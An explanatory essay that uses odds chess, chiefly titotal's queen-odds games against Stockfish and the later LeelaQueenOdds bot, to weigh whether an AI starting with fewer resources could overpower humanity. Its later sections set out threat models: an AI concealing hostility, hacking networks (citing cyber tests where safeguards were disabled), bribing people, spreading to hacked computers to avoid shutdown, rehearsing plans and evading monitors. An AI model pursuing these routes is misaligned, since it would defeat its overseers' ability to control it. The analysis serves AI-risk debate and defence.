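The ratings in the last column are rough. By the Elo formula, a 2% score against a 3549 opponent corresponds to about 2870, not 2750. The samples are also small. After nine wins in ten games, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and four games provide very little evidence. But titotal clearly outplayed Stockfish with an extra queen and was badly outplayed with an extra rook.

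At queen odds, titotal kept every piece protected and traded whenever possible. The human starts with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a 30% lead. Trading off all the bishops and knights makes it 27 to 18, a 50% lead, and leaves Stockfish few pieces to attack with. Titotal lost only once, after blundering the queen.

The extra rook was much less useful because it takes so long to come into play. In one game titotal was about three points ahead, with a rook and an extra pawn against a knight. titotal saw that moving the rook one square up or down would let the knight attack the king and rook together, and moved it to c4 instead. Stockfish checked with the knight on h3, driving the king to f1, then attacked the king and rook with a bishop. Only moving the rook to b2 would have kept the advantage. titotal's one win at this handicap came from an opening that allowed a series of even trades,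 which led to an endgame where each side had a knight and titotal had two extra pawns.

titotal played against Lichess's strongest computer level, with a search depth of 22 and one second per move, and called it full-strength Stockfish. Kaufman later said that this level is far below full strength. However, titotal also tried queen odds against the deeper search on Lichess's analysis board and still won easily, so the short search probably wasn't the main reason for the result.

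### The argument from the games

titotal's reasoning can be set out in seven steps:

1. By Miles's argument, we should expect a much more capable side to win, whatever the details.
2. Stockfish is vastly better at chess than titotal.
3. The same argument therefore predicts that Stockfish will beat titotal even without its queen.
4. titotal won nine games out of ten.
5. Superior skill therefore doesn't guarantee a win, and there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.
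6. A rogue AI that people discover early could face such an imbalance. The world's militaries might combine against it while it still depended on humans for electricity and servers.
7. Victory for the AI is therefore not "obvious", and the details of the conflict matter.

titotal added that a weaker AI under human control might help people defeat a much more capable rogue one. The post also concedes that the games say very little about how big an advantage humanity would need in reality.

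For chess, the argument works as far as the fifth step, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. That counterexample was available without playing Stockfish, because a lone king can't checkmate anyone, and titotal says before the first game that beating one would be easy. The games added an estimate of where the limit lies. For a player rated about 1100, it seemed to be around two bishops, and a queen was more than enough.

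titotal's post drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum with many members who work on AI risk. One commenter said it gave "essentially zero information" about any important question, partly because chess is so unlike the real world. Another found it obvious that someone with enough extra options can beat a smarter opponent. A third replied that the experiment was cheap and that its result could have been different. If Stockfish had kept winning despite an overwhelming disadvantage, this commenter would have changed their mind somewhat.

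That reply is fair, because people didn't know what would happen. One reader had predicted that titotal would win 1% of games at queen odds and would need odds of a queen and a rook to win half.

### What the critics noticed in 2023

The most important objection was that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test. It chooses moves assuming that its opponent will reply perfectly, so it has little reason to make a losing position difficult for a person. A LessWrong user called lc compared it to an AI that is planning a takeover but never sends a dangerous design to a biology lab, because it assumes the staff are as intelligent as it is and would see what the design was for.

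Players on Hacker News, a technology forum, had noticed the same thing in their own games. One of them, shric, had about the same rating as titotal and had also played Stockfish at queen odds. In the thread about titotal's experiment, shric wrote that strong humans were much harder to beat at those odds than Stockfish, especially in fast games, because they used tricks to win material back. Another user, billforsternz, said engines often seem to give up in losing positions. On LessWrong, someone who practised winning endgames against Stockfish complained that its king ran away to delay checkmate, which made the win easier because the king was no longer there to defend.

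Stockfish does set some traps. Its knight check on h3 punished a mistake that titotal had made while avoiding another trap. Stockfish finds such tactics when they are also its best moves, but it won't choose a worse move just because a player rated 1100 is likely to answer it badly.

One commenter thought titotal should have used Stockfish's contempt setting, which might have helped the engine. But a Hacker News user who recommended playing Leela instead said Stockfish's developers had removed that setting in version 12.

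The writer gwern raised a separate problem, that Stockfish had not been trained to start without a queen, because its developers test and tune it almost entirely on ordinary games. titotal, by contrast, could work out a new strategy for odds games. The reader who had predicted 1% felt "cheated" by this, having expected titotal to play like an ordinary 1100 player. If titotal adapted better than Stockfish, the games understate how much material it takes to make up for a gap in skill. The same reader suggested testing weaker and stronger versions of Stockfish against each other, which is roughly what Hintze did.

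Two grandmasters' results also suggested that a better odds-giver was possible. Hikaru Nakamura had reached a Chess.com rating of 2500 while sacrificing his queen in every game, and Aman Hambleton had reached 2100 while giving his up for a pawn on the third or fourth move. These handicaps are smaller than full queen odds, since the grandmaster gets something for the queen and often draws the opposing king out of position, and the games were fast. Still, both players were beating people far stronger than titotal.

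Kaufman estimates that a player rated 1400 would have an even chance against Magnus Carlsen at queen odds, which supports the same conclusion. If his rating scale roughly matches titotal's, a player rated 1100 would score about 15%. So Carlsen would probably have won most of the games that Stockfish lost, even though he is about 700 points weaker than Stockfish in ordinary chess.

lc proposed a remedy in the same discussion. A developer could train a model on the enormous collections of online games to predict what a person of a given rating would play, then use those predictions to choose moves that would probably lead to mistakes. Leela's volunteers later built something very similar, though they used human-like nets as training opponents for Leela.

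### The same handicap against Leela

When LeelaQueenOdds appeared, the LessWrong user simplegeometry pointed it out to titotal's readers. Its strength was between 2000 and 2900 on the Lichess scale, depending on the time control, so it would easily beat a player rated 1600. Another commenter offered to bet money that titotal couldn't win close to 90% of games against it.

titotal's result can be put on the same scale. A 90% score corresponds to a gap of about 380 points, so against a player rated 1600 in rapid, Stockfish performed at about 1220 without its queen. The other figures in the table are the Leela team's estimates.

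| Date | Engine | Adapted to odds with | Break-even Lichess rating at queen odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Stockfish 14 | Nothing | About 1220 |
| Early 2024 | Leela | Contempt | About 1800 in rapid |
| December 2024 | Leela | Odds net | 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control |
| Spring 2025 | Leela | Odds net and search contempt | 2767 in blitz, with Leela as White |

The first figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten games, and titotal doesn't mention a time control. But even if titotal's true win rate was 55%, Stockfish's figure would be at most about 1560. The last figure is for blitz, which favours the engine.

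If the December 2024 bot broke even with players rated 2000 at slow speeds, a player rated 1600 would score about 9% against it. With the same extra queen, titotal had scored 90% against Stockfish.

In material terms, titotal broke even with Stockfish at odds of roughly two bishops, worth 7 points on the Leela team's scale of piece values. By the team's rule of thumb, a player 400 rating points below the bot's break-even rating at queen odds needs an extra queen and two knights, worth 15 points, for an even game against Leela. The rule is crude and probably overrates Leela when it has few pieces left, since a near-beginner beat it with two extra bishops and two extra knights. Still, the limit is far higher than the Stockfish games suggested.

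Some people have played both kinds of engine. Järviniemi, whose comment appears in the *'AI chess' directory* on gwern's website, had a Lichess rating of about 2100 at short time controls and beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first try. Against LeelaQueenOdds, Järviniemi needed more than 50 games to win one with a minute per player plus a second per move. With three minutes plus two seconds per move, the games were competitive. M Ansari's games at queen odds had shown the same contrast between the engines.

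LessWrong members later reassessed the post in the site's annual review, where they vote on which older posts have held up. One reviewer voted against it because LeelaQueenOdds had "severely undermined" its main result. Another agreed that the post was wrong but still liked it because people in the comments had correctly predicted that an engine like Leela's odds bots was possible.

The second reviewer also asked which objection mattered more, that Stockfish assumes a perfect opponent or that it wasn't trained to play without a queen. The reviewer had expected the first to matter more but found the evidence unclear, because the odds nets addressed both at once.

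The stages of Leela's development help a little in separating the causes. With contempt, which changed the assumed opponent but involved no training on missing pieces, Leela's break-even rating was already several hundred points above Stockfish's, though other differences between the engines may explain some of that gap. Search contempt, which also changed only how Leela treats its opponent, brought another large gain. The assumption about the opponent was therefore probably a major cause. Training mattered too. Before Leela had an odds net, it coped reasonably well without a rook and a knight but played poorly without a bishop. If Stockfish had a similar weakness, this may be one reason titotal did so much better at two-bishop odds than at rook odds.

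Leela's success doesn't show that Miles's comparison holds in general. Strong players still beat LeelaQueenOdds when they have enough time, and weaker ones beat Leela when it gives up more pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* also concludes from chess engines that superintelligence is not omnipotence. But people now also use odds chess to argue for the power of intelligence. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Jeremy Gillen recommends playing Leela to anyone who believes that structural advantages usually beat intelligence, and says a friend understood AI risk better after a conversation about the bot.

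### Estimating a limit from one system

titotal's games measured how large a handicap Stockfish could overcome. To know how much skill can overcome, we need the best result that any system could achieve. If H(s) is the largest handicap at which system *s* still scores 50% against a given player, then

limit = the maximum of H(s) over all systems that someone could build

A test of one system gives one value of H(s), and the maximum can't be lower than that, which is why gwern described experiments like titotal's as lower bounds in 2023. An engine's win at queen odds proves that winning is possible, but a loss shows only that this engine couldn't win with these settings.

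titotal's conclusion that a limit exists doesn't depend on its exact location, so it survives. The claim that an amateur needs only an extra queen to beat a superhuman chess player doesn't. It depended on an engine that nobody had designed for the task.

The clearest warning was how weaker players did at the same handicap. If Carlsen can do better than Stockfish without a queen, then Stockfish's losses can't be due to a limit on what chess skill can achieve. Anyone who tests a single system should look for this kind of mismatch and try adapting the system before concluding that the task is too hard. One of the commenters who most welcomed titotal's experiment said a proper study would at least have to fine-tune the engine for odds games.

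Specialists also underestimated how much material an engine could give up and still compete with strong players. In a message from March 2025 that a commenter copied under titotal's post, Kaufman wrote that there must be limits, but "we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were". He said that ten years earlier, people would have taken it as a joke that an engine could one day hold its own against grandmasters in blitz without a queen. He now estimated that a player would need a Lichess blitz rating of 3200 to break even at knight odds with five minutes each plus three seconds a move, which was higher than Carlsen's 3131. Earlier that year, an international master had judged from an older version's match that Leela had "very slim chances" of winning even one game in its classical match with Joel Benjamin, but it won the fifth.

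The December 2025 net gained only about 50 points at queen odds. That could mean Leela is approaching the limit, or just that a few volunteers have run out of easy improvements.

The player with more material can improve too, as Jeffery Xiong did during Leela Chess Zero's queen-for-knight challenge. A test against inexperienced opponents may therefore overestimate how much material an engine can give up and still win.

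## What do odds games imply for an AI that starts with fewer resources than humanity?

In odds chess, neither the more capable side nor the side with more resources always wins. An amateur has beaten Stockfish at queen odds, and Leela has won games despite starting with less material. These results aren't enough to predict who would win a conflict between humanity and an AI, because that depends on how closely the world resembles a chess game.

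### The argument and its premises

People who bring up Leela in debates about AI risk rarely spell out the argument. One way to do it is:

1. A far more skilled player can win from an objectively lost position, because the opponent makes mistakes.
2. A future AI could be as far ahead of people in a real conflict as Leela is in chess.
3. People's mistakes in that conflict would cost them their advantage in resources, as mistakes do in chess.
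4. The advantage would be small enough for those mistakes to use up.
5. So an AI could defeat humanity despite starting with fewer resources.

Leela's games establish the first premise. They provide almost no evidence about the fourth, because we have no way to convert queens into an equivalent number of armies, factories or data centres. An extra queen gives a 30% lead in textbook points, but titotal thinks humanity would need a far larger lead in population, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered.

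Losing to an engine from a winning position is a good way to correct overconfidence, but it doesn't show how safe humanity's position is. One critic on LessWrong considered it almost too obvious to say that the material an amateur needs against Stockfish shows "basically nothing" about what people would need against an AGI. The critic is right about the size of the advantage, and Jeremy Gillen doesn't claim to know it. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, he only recommends the games for "adding some nuance" to the intuition that structural advantages beat intelligence. Olli Järviniemi drew a similar lesson from playing LeelaQueenOdds. In a comment under titotal's post, Järviniemi described feeling the bot attack weak spots, being unable to do much about it, and coming to accept at a gut level that an opponent can systematically exploit human blind spots.

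The second premise is about skill. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that chess is unusual because human limitations leave a machine so much room to do better. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits how well anyone can do, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

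Several of titotal's readers expected the opposite. One pointed out that anybody can draw at tic-tac-toe against an opponent of unlimited intelligence, because the game offers so few choices. Skill matters more in chess because it offers more choices, and the world offers vastly more than chess. The reader compared humanity to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and still forgets the rules. Another reader replied that the world is also far less predictable than chess, and that no matter how clever a forecaster is, predicting the weather a year ahead would take absurdly precise knowledge.

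Both arguments are sound within limits. Skill matters more when there are more options and less when chance decides more of the result. An AI could therefore be much better than people at designing a weapon but only slightly better at predicting how a government will respond to it.

### Hidden plans

Both chess players see the whole board and know they are playing, but an AI could be hostile without anyone knowing. One of titotal's readers expected any capable AI to "act nice until it's already in a winning position". Another said that a clever side with few resources would cooperate, make alliances, deceive people, hide, and gather resources in secret instead of fighting. On this view, an early open war is unlikely because even a person in the AI's place would choose a better strategy.

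In an odds game, the human has the full advantage from the first move. In a concealed conflict, the AI's handicap is the advantage people still have when they notice the conflict. If the AI has been gathering resources for a year by then, the handicap should be measured at the end of that year rather than the beginning.

Secrecy can also protect people. A reader of titotal's post doubted that an AI could work out the locations of every military bunker and nuclear submarine, since intelligence can't produce facts without evidence. Developers can also inspect an AI in ways that no chess player can inspect an opponent. They can log what it does, run copies of it, and place it in tests that it may not be able to tell from real situations. Whether these advantages outweigh the AI's advantage from concealing its intentions depends on whether monitoring works, which we can't learn from chess.

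### Actions that no rulebook allows

An AI in the world could look for actions that nobody has thought to prevent, whereas Leela can't edit the position, bribe the arbiter or persuade its opponent to resign. titotal accepts that the real world's larger number of possible strategies, compared with chess, and its potential for new technology favour the more intelligent side.

But people aren't bound by fixed rules either. Readers of titotal's post argued about Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's scheme to counterfeit British banknotes. One thought such attacks showed how easily a ruthless opponent could bring down human institutions. Another replied that a government could use tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances, then issue notes that are harder to forge. While a chess player who falls into a trap can't change how the bishop moves, a government can suspend trading, disconnect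 a network or pass an emergency law, provided it understands what is happening in time.

Odds games are a poor guide to the effect of speed because chess players take turns. Leela needs a second or two for a move and then has to wait for the human. As another reader noted, an AI that thinks much faster than people could act a thousand times before they respond once. That would be a large advantage in a computer network, where actions take milliseconds. It would help less with building a factory or growing cells in a laboratory, where machines and biological processes limit how fast the work can go.

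### Resources that grow or change hands

Chess material only declines, except when a pawn promotes. In the real world, both sides can build more of what they need, which can favour the side that starts ahead. In Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players grow armies from a single starting square, a small early advantage can compound for hundreds of turns, according to *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*.

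If the weaker side grows faster, though, a large head start may not last very long. Suppose people control *R* times as many resources as the AI, and the AI halves that ratio every *T* months. It catches up after

T × log₂(R) months

If people start with a million times the AI's resources and the AI halves that ratio every three months, their lead lasts about five years, because a million is about 20 doublings. Making the lead ten times larger adds only about ten months. This calculation ignores shortages of chips or electricity and assumes that people don't respond, but it shows why a difference in growth rates can matter more than the starting gap. Odds chess has no equivalent to this growth.

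Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regard a lack of resources as a temporary obstacle. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story in which an AI starts on a company's computers, obtains money and more computing power over the internet, and gets people to do its physical work until it can manage without them. The story is meant to illustrate how this could happen, and they don't claim to know the actual route. MIRI's essay *The Problem* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought AI could reach his company's fourth safety level between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic associates that level with, among other things, AI that can copy itself, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely.

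Theft changes the balance twice because the AI gains what people lose, just as a shogi player can use the pieces they capture. Who can use a resource matters much more than who legally owns it. In a sudden conflict, much of humanity's wealth would be about as useful as a rook in the opening, when it is still stuck in the corner.

People can also change sides, because the AI might persuade, blackmail or pay them. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about persuasion apply less to payment, because someone who takes a well-paid job isn't acting against their own interests as far as they can tell, and may not know who the employer is. The possibility of changing sides mostly favours the AI, since titotal is surely right that betrayal helps the cleverer schemer. However, any accomplice might become suspicious and talk.

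### A test outside games

An AI could take resources by breaking into computers, and researchers have recently measured how well models do this. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers did not deliberately leave attackers a way in and had the network's security reviewed.

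| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, which also reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

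A few hundred dollars' worth of computing thus overcame months of professional work. But the conditions strongly favoured the attacker, so the odds against it were lighter than that comparison suggests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In chess terms, the defender set up the pieces carefully but never moved, and the attacker started with an advantage. The $168 also excludes the cost of developing the model.

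Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate test by a security company. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on tasks that involved finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks it scored 52%, compared with 51%. It did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. An AI with few resources would need to be good at both breaking in and staying hidden. If the evasion score reflects how well a model avoids detection, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol mostly at breaking in.

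The AISI result supports a narrow version of the third premise: a capable model can exploit people's security mistakes to get into a network at low cost. It doesn't show that the model could keep that access once people responded, or use it to gain power outside the network.

### Electricity and hardware

Leela depends on working hardware, and it has lost odds games because one of Kaufman's computers crashed or restarted, whatever the position on the board. An AI would likewise depend on electricity, chips, cooling and the people who maintain them. This dependence is the clearest advantage people have at the start. It is more like an exposed enemy king than an extra queen, because losing its hardware could defeat the AI regardless of what else it controls.

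The advantage shrinks if the AI can spread. A reader in another LessWrong discussion imagined it running on millions of hacked home computers. Copies on slow, scattered machines would probably be less capable than copies in a data centre, but they would be much harder to switch off.

People might also hesitate to shut down an AI on suspicion alone. One of titotal's readers asked what was stopping anyone from firing a missile at GPT-4's servers. The obstacles include the law, the cost, and the disruption to everyone else who relies on the same data centres, including governments, hospitals and banks.

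Depending on people also gives the AI a reason to wait. As long as it needs them to run power stations and make chips, defeating them would cut off its own supply of both electricity and hardware. It would have to either cooperate or first build replacements for them, which would take time and might attract attention.

### Help from other AIs, and from other people

Organisers of odds matches don't let the human use an engine, which would change nearly every result. With an extra queen and Stockfish choosing the moves, a beginner would beat Leela, because Stockfish would make so few mistakes. It wouldn't have to be as good as Leela at odds play, only good enough to keep a large lead. M Ansari's doubts in Kaufman's thread about whether Leela's tricks work against engines support this.

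That supports titotal's suggestion that a weaker but controllable AI could help people against a stronger one. The assistant would have to be competent in the relevant area and on their side. Chess engines such as Leela and Stockfish aren't built to lose on purpose or to persuade each other to change sides. Outside chess, an AI assistant might share the rogue system's faults or help it, especially if the same developer made both.

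In one LessWrong exchange, a participant proposed thinking of safeguards, such as interpretability (examining what happens inside a model), as extra pieces. Another objected that Stockfish did badly without its queen because it had never trained for that situation, while an advanced AI would have learned about the safeguards in training and could plan around them. That is a fair objection to safeguards that rely on surprise, but others can work even if the AI knows about them.

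People can also check one another. Suppose someone makes a serious mistake on 1% of decisions and a colleague catches 90% of those mistakes. The rate of uncaught mistakes falls to 0.1%, and over 60 decisions the chance of at least one drops from 45% to 6%. This works only if the colleague doesn't share the same blind spots, which a skilled opponent would look for.

However, nobody controls humanity the way a chess player controls their pieces. Governments and companies compete, disagree about the danger and keep secrets from each other. A reader of titotal's post doubted that large numbers of people would ever work together against an AI. If they don't, the relevant comparison is between the AI and one company or country at a time. But this division also means that no single blunder can lose everything humanity has, as long as the groups don't all depend on the same systems.

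More time would help people coordinate, just as an hour on the clock helped Joel Benjamin. But Leela gained nothing from the extra time, while an AI in the real world could use a delay to gather resources. Delay therefore helps people when they can use it to inspect and restrict an AI before it acts, though it may help an AI that is already growing unobserved.

### One conflict

Scores in odds chess are averages, so a player who would lose seven games in ten might still win a single decisive game. Where chance plays a larger role than in chess, a single result would be even less certain. The favourite, whether humanity or the AI, therefore has less reason for confidence than its average score suggests.

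People also get better at odds games by losing them, as ArnieChipmunk did against Leela. Humanity can't learn from losing a conflict that ends with an AI in control. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but there may be nobody left to study the first failure with a powerful enough AI.

Less capable systems may fail first, and people could then learn from their attempts. This is less reassuring if there are many attempts. If people have a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, their chance of stopping a thousand in a row is only 37%. That calculation assumes defences never improve. If every failed attempt leads to better defences, later attempts are less likely to succeed, but only if the systems making them are about as capable as the ones people have already stopped.

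### Rehearsal

Leela won at queen odds after playing hundreds of thousands of practice games against human-like opponents. It could lose any of them without consequences, every game had a clear result, and the rules were the same as in the real games. An AI planning against people would need some substitute for this kind of practice.

Written records are the most obvious source of information about how people behave. A model trained on history, news, novels and private messages has seen people act in a huge range of situations, but those records don't show what people would have done if someone had acted differently. Leela's trainers, by contrast, could find out what happens after a strange move by playing it.

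A widely used AI can do some of that experimentation in its conversations with users. It can see which arguments people accept, which requests make them suspicious and which errors they overlook. But these are usually low-stakes exchanges with individuals, so the AI learns less from them about how a cabinet or an army behaves in a crisis.

Simulations are closer to what Leela had. An AI could have other models play the officials, engineers and journalists in its plan, and run the plan many times. But it would learn the habits of the simulated people, including any that real people don't share.

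Good simulators are much easier to build for some tasks than for others. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* reports that its program beat the game's two top-ranked humans 199–70 after 260 billion steps of training. At one step per second, that would take more than 8,000 years. The developer could train it for that many steps because the game's rules are simple and a new simulator made them run 10,000 times faster. Hacking is also fairly easy to rehearse, because an attacker can install the target's software and practise on it in private. Predicting governments is harder to rehearse, because there is no copy of a foreign ministry to practise on. We should therefore expect AI to become far better than people at hacking well before it becomes far better at predicting governments, unless skills from one carry over to the other.

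The imitation doesn't have to be very accurate in chess. Maia, one of the human-like nets used in the early training, predicts only about half of the moves people make. That is enough because a trap that fails rarely loses the game, and Leela can set another. In the world, a failed attempt might expose the AI. If an attempt succeeds with probability *s* and exposes the AI with probability *c*, and it keeps trying until one or the other happens, its chance of success is

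s / (s + c)

| Chance that an attempt exposes the AI | Overall success if each attempt works 5% of the time | Overall success if each works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 95% |
| 5% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |

The probabilities are invented, and exposure wouldn't always end the conflict, but they show that the AI needs a better model of people when the consequences of failure are worse. A rough idea of how people react is enough if the AI can try things almost without risk, but it has to predict them much better if they are watching it closely. Good monitoring therefore makes rehearsal more important, and also makes it harder to rehearse on real people.

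A program with a wrong model of its opponent can do worse than one with only a rough model. The team page *Human games* describes how an attacking program that reliably beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, lost convincingly to Tony Wang, a novice player on the team that built the attacker. The team warns that the test is imperfect because the attacker modeled Wang as KataGo with almost no search. Still, it lost to a beginner because its training had prepared it for a different opponent.

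In a conflict with humanity, an AI would also have to model particular people. Gillen notes that Leela trained against an aggregate of human play, but an AI with access to an official's messages could study that individual, perhaps using far more material than any chess player's games provide.

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI control research group, count lack of practice as one of an AI's main handicaps. In a passage that Gillen quotes, they compare a scheming AI with a red team, the people a developer asks to attack its safeguards. A red team can learn from a failed attack and try again. An AI that fails may get caught, and even if it doesn't, it may not remember what it learned. They also expect the AI to know less about the safeguards than the red team does and to have less time to reason unmonitored. These handicaps apply to the early, roughly human-level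 systems they have in mind, and developers could remove some of them by giving later models longer memories.

It is also possible that a general AI would need much less practice than Leela. titotal adapted to queen odds from the first game, which Stockfish couldn't do. An AI that can adapt like this may be able to work out by reasoning what Leela learned from half a million games. But titotal was a queen ahead and only needed a simple plan. Making up a large deficit against people who are looking for tricks is harder, and nobody has shown that general reasoning is enough to do it.

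### Capability and power

A chess player who finds a good move can always play it, but an AI with a good plan may be unable to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system may be capable of running a power grid without having access to one. They therefore recommend focusing on keeping capability from turning into power, with measures such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

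Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a capable AI would be good at getting access. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky compared humanity's position to a ten-year-old playing Stockfish. Like Robert Miles's comparison, this one gives both players a full set of pieces, so it doesn't show that an AI could win with fewer starting resources. That requires the further claim that the AI could acquire the resources it lacks, which Yudkowsky and Soares base on the many ways to obtain money, computers and human help over the internet.

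An AI may not have to take many resources, because companies have strong commercial reasons to give their AI systems more money, access and computing power. Odds chess leaves this out, since the human never gives Leela its queen back during the game. Gillen considered whether odds chess could settle the dispute about AI control, the plan to confine AIs and have them do safety research. He decided that it couldn't, since he mostly agrees with supporters of control about how likely a near-human-level AI is to escape. He worries instead that people would struggle to tell good research from research that only looks good, and that when a confined AI fails to solve the problem, its developers will keep making it smarter and giving it more tools.
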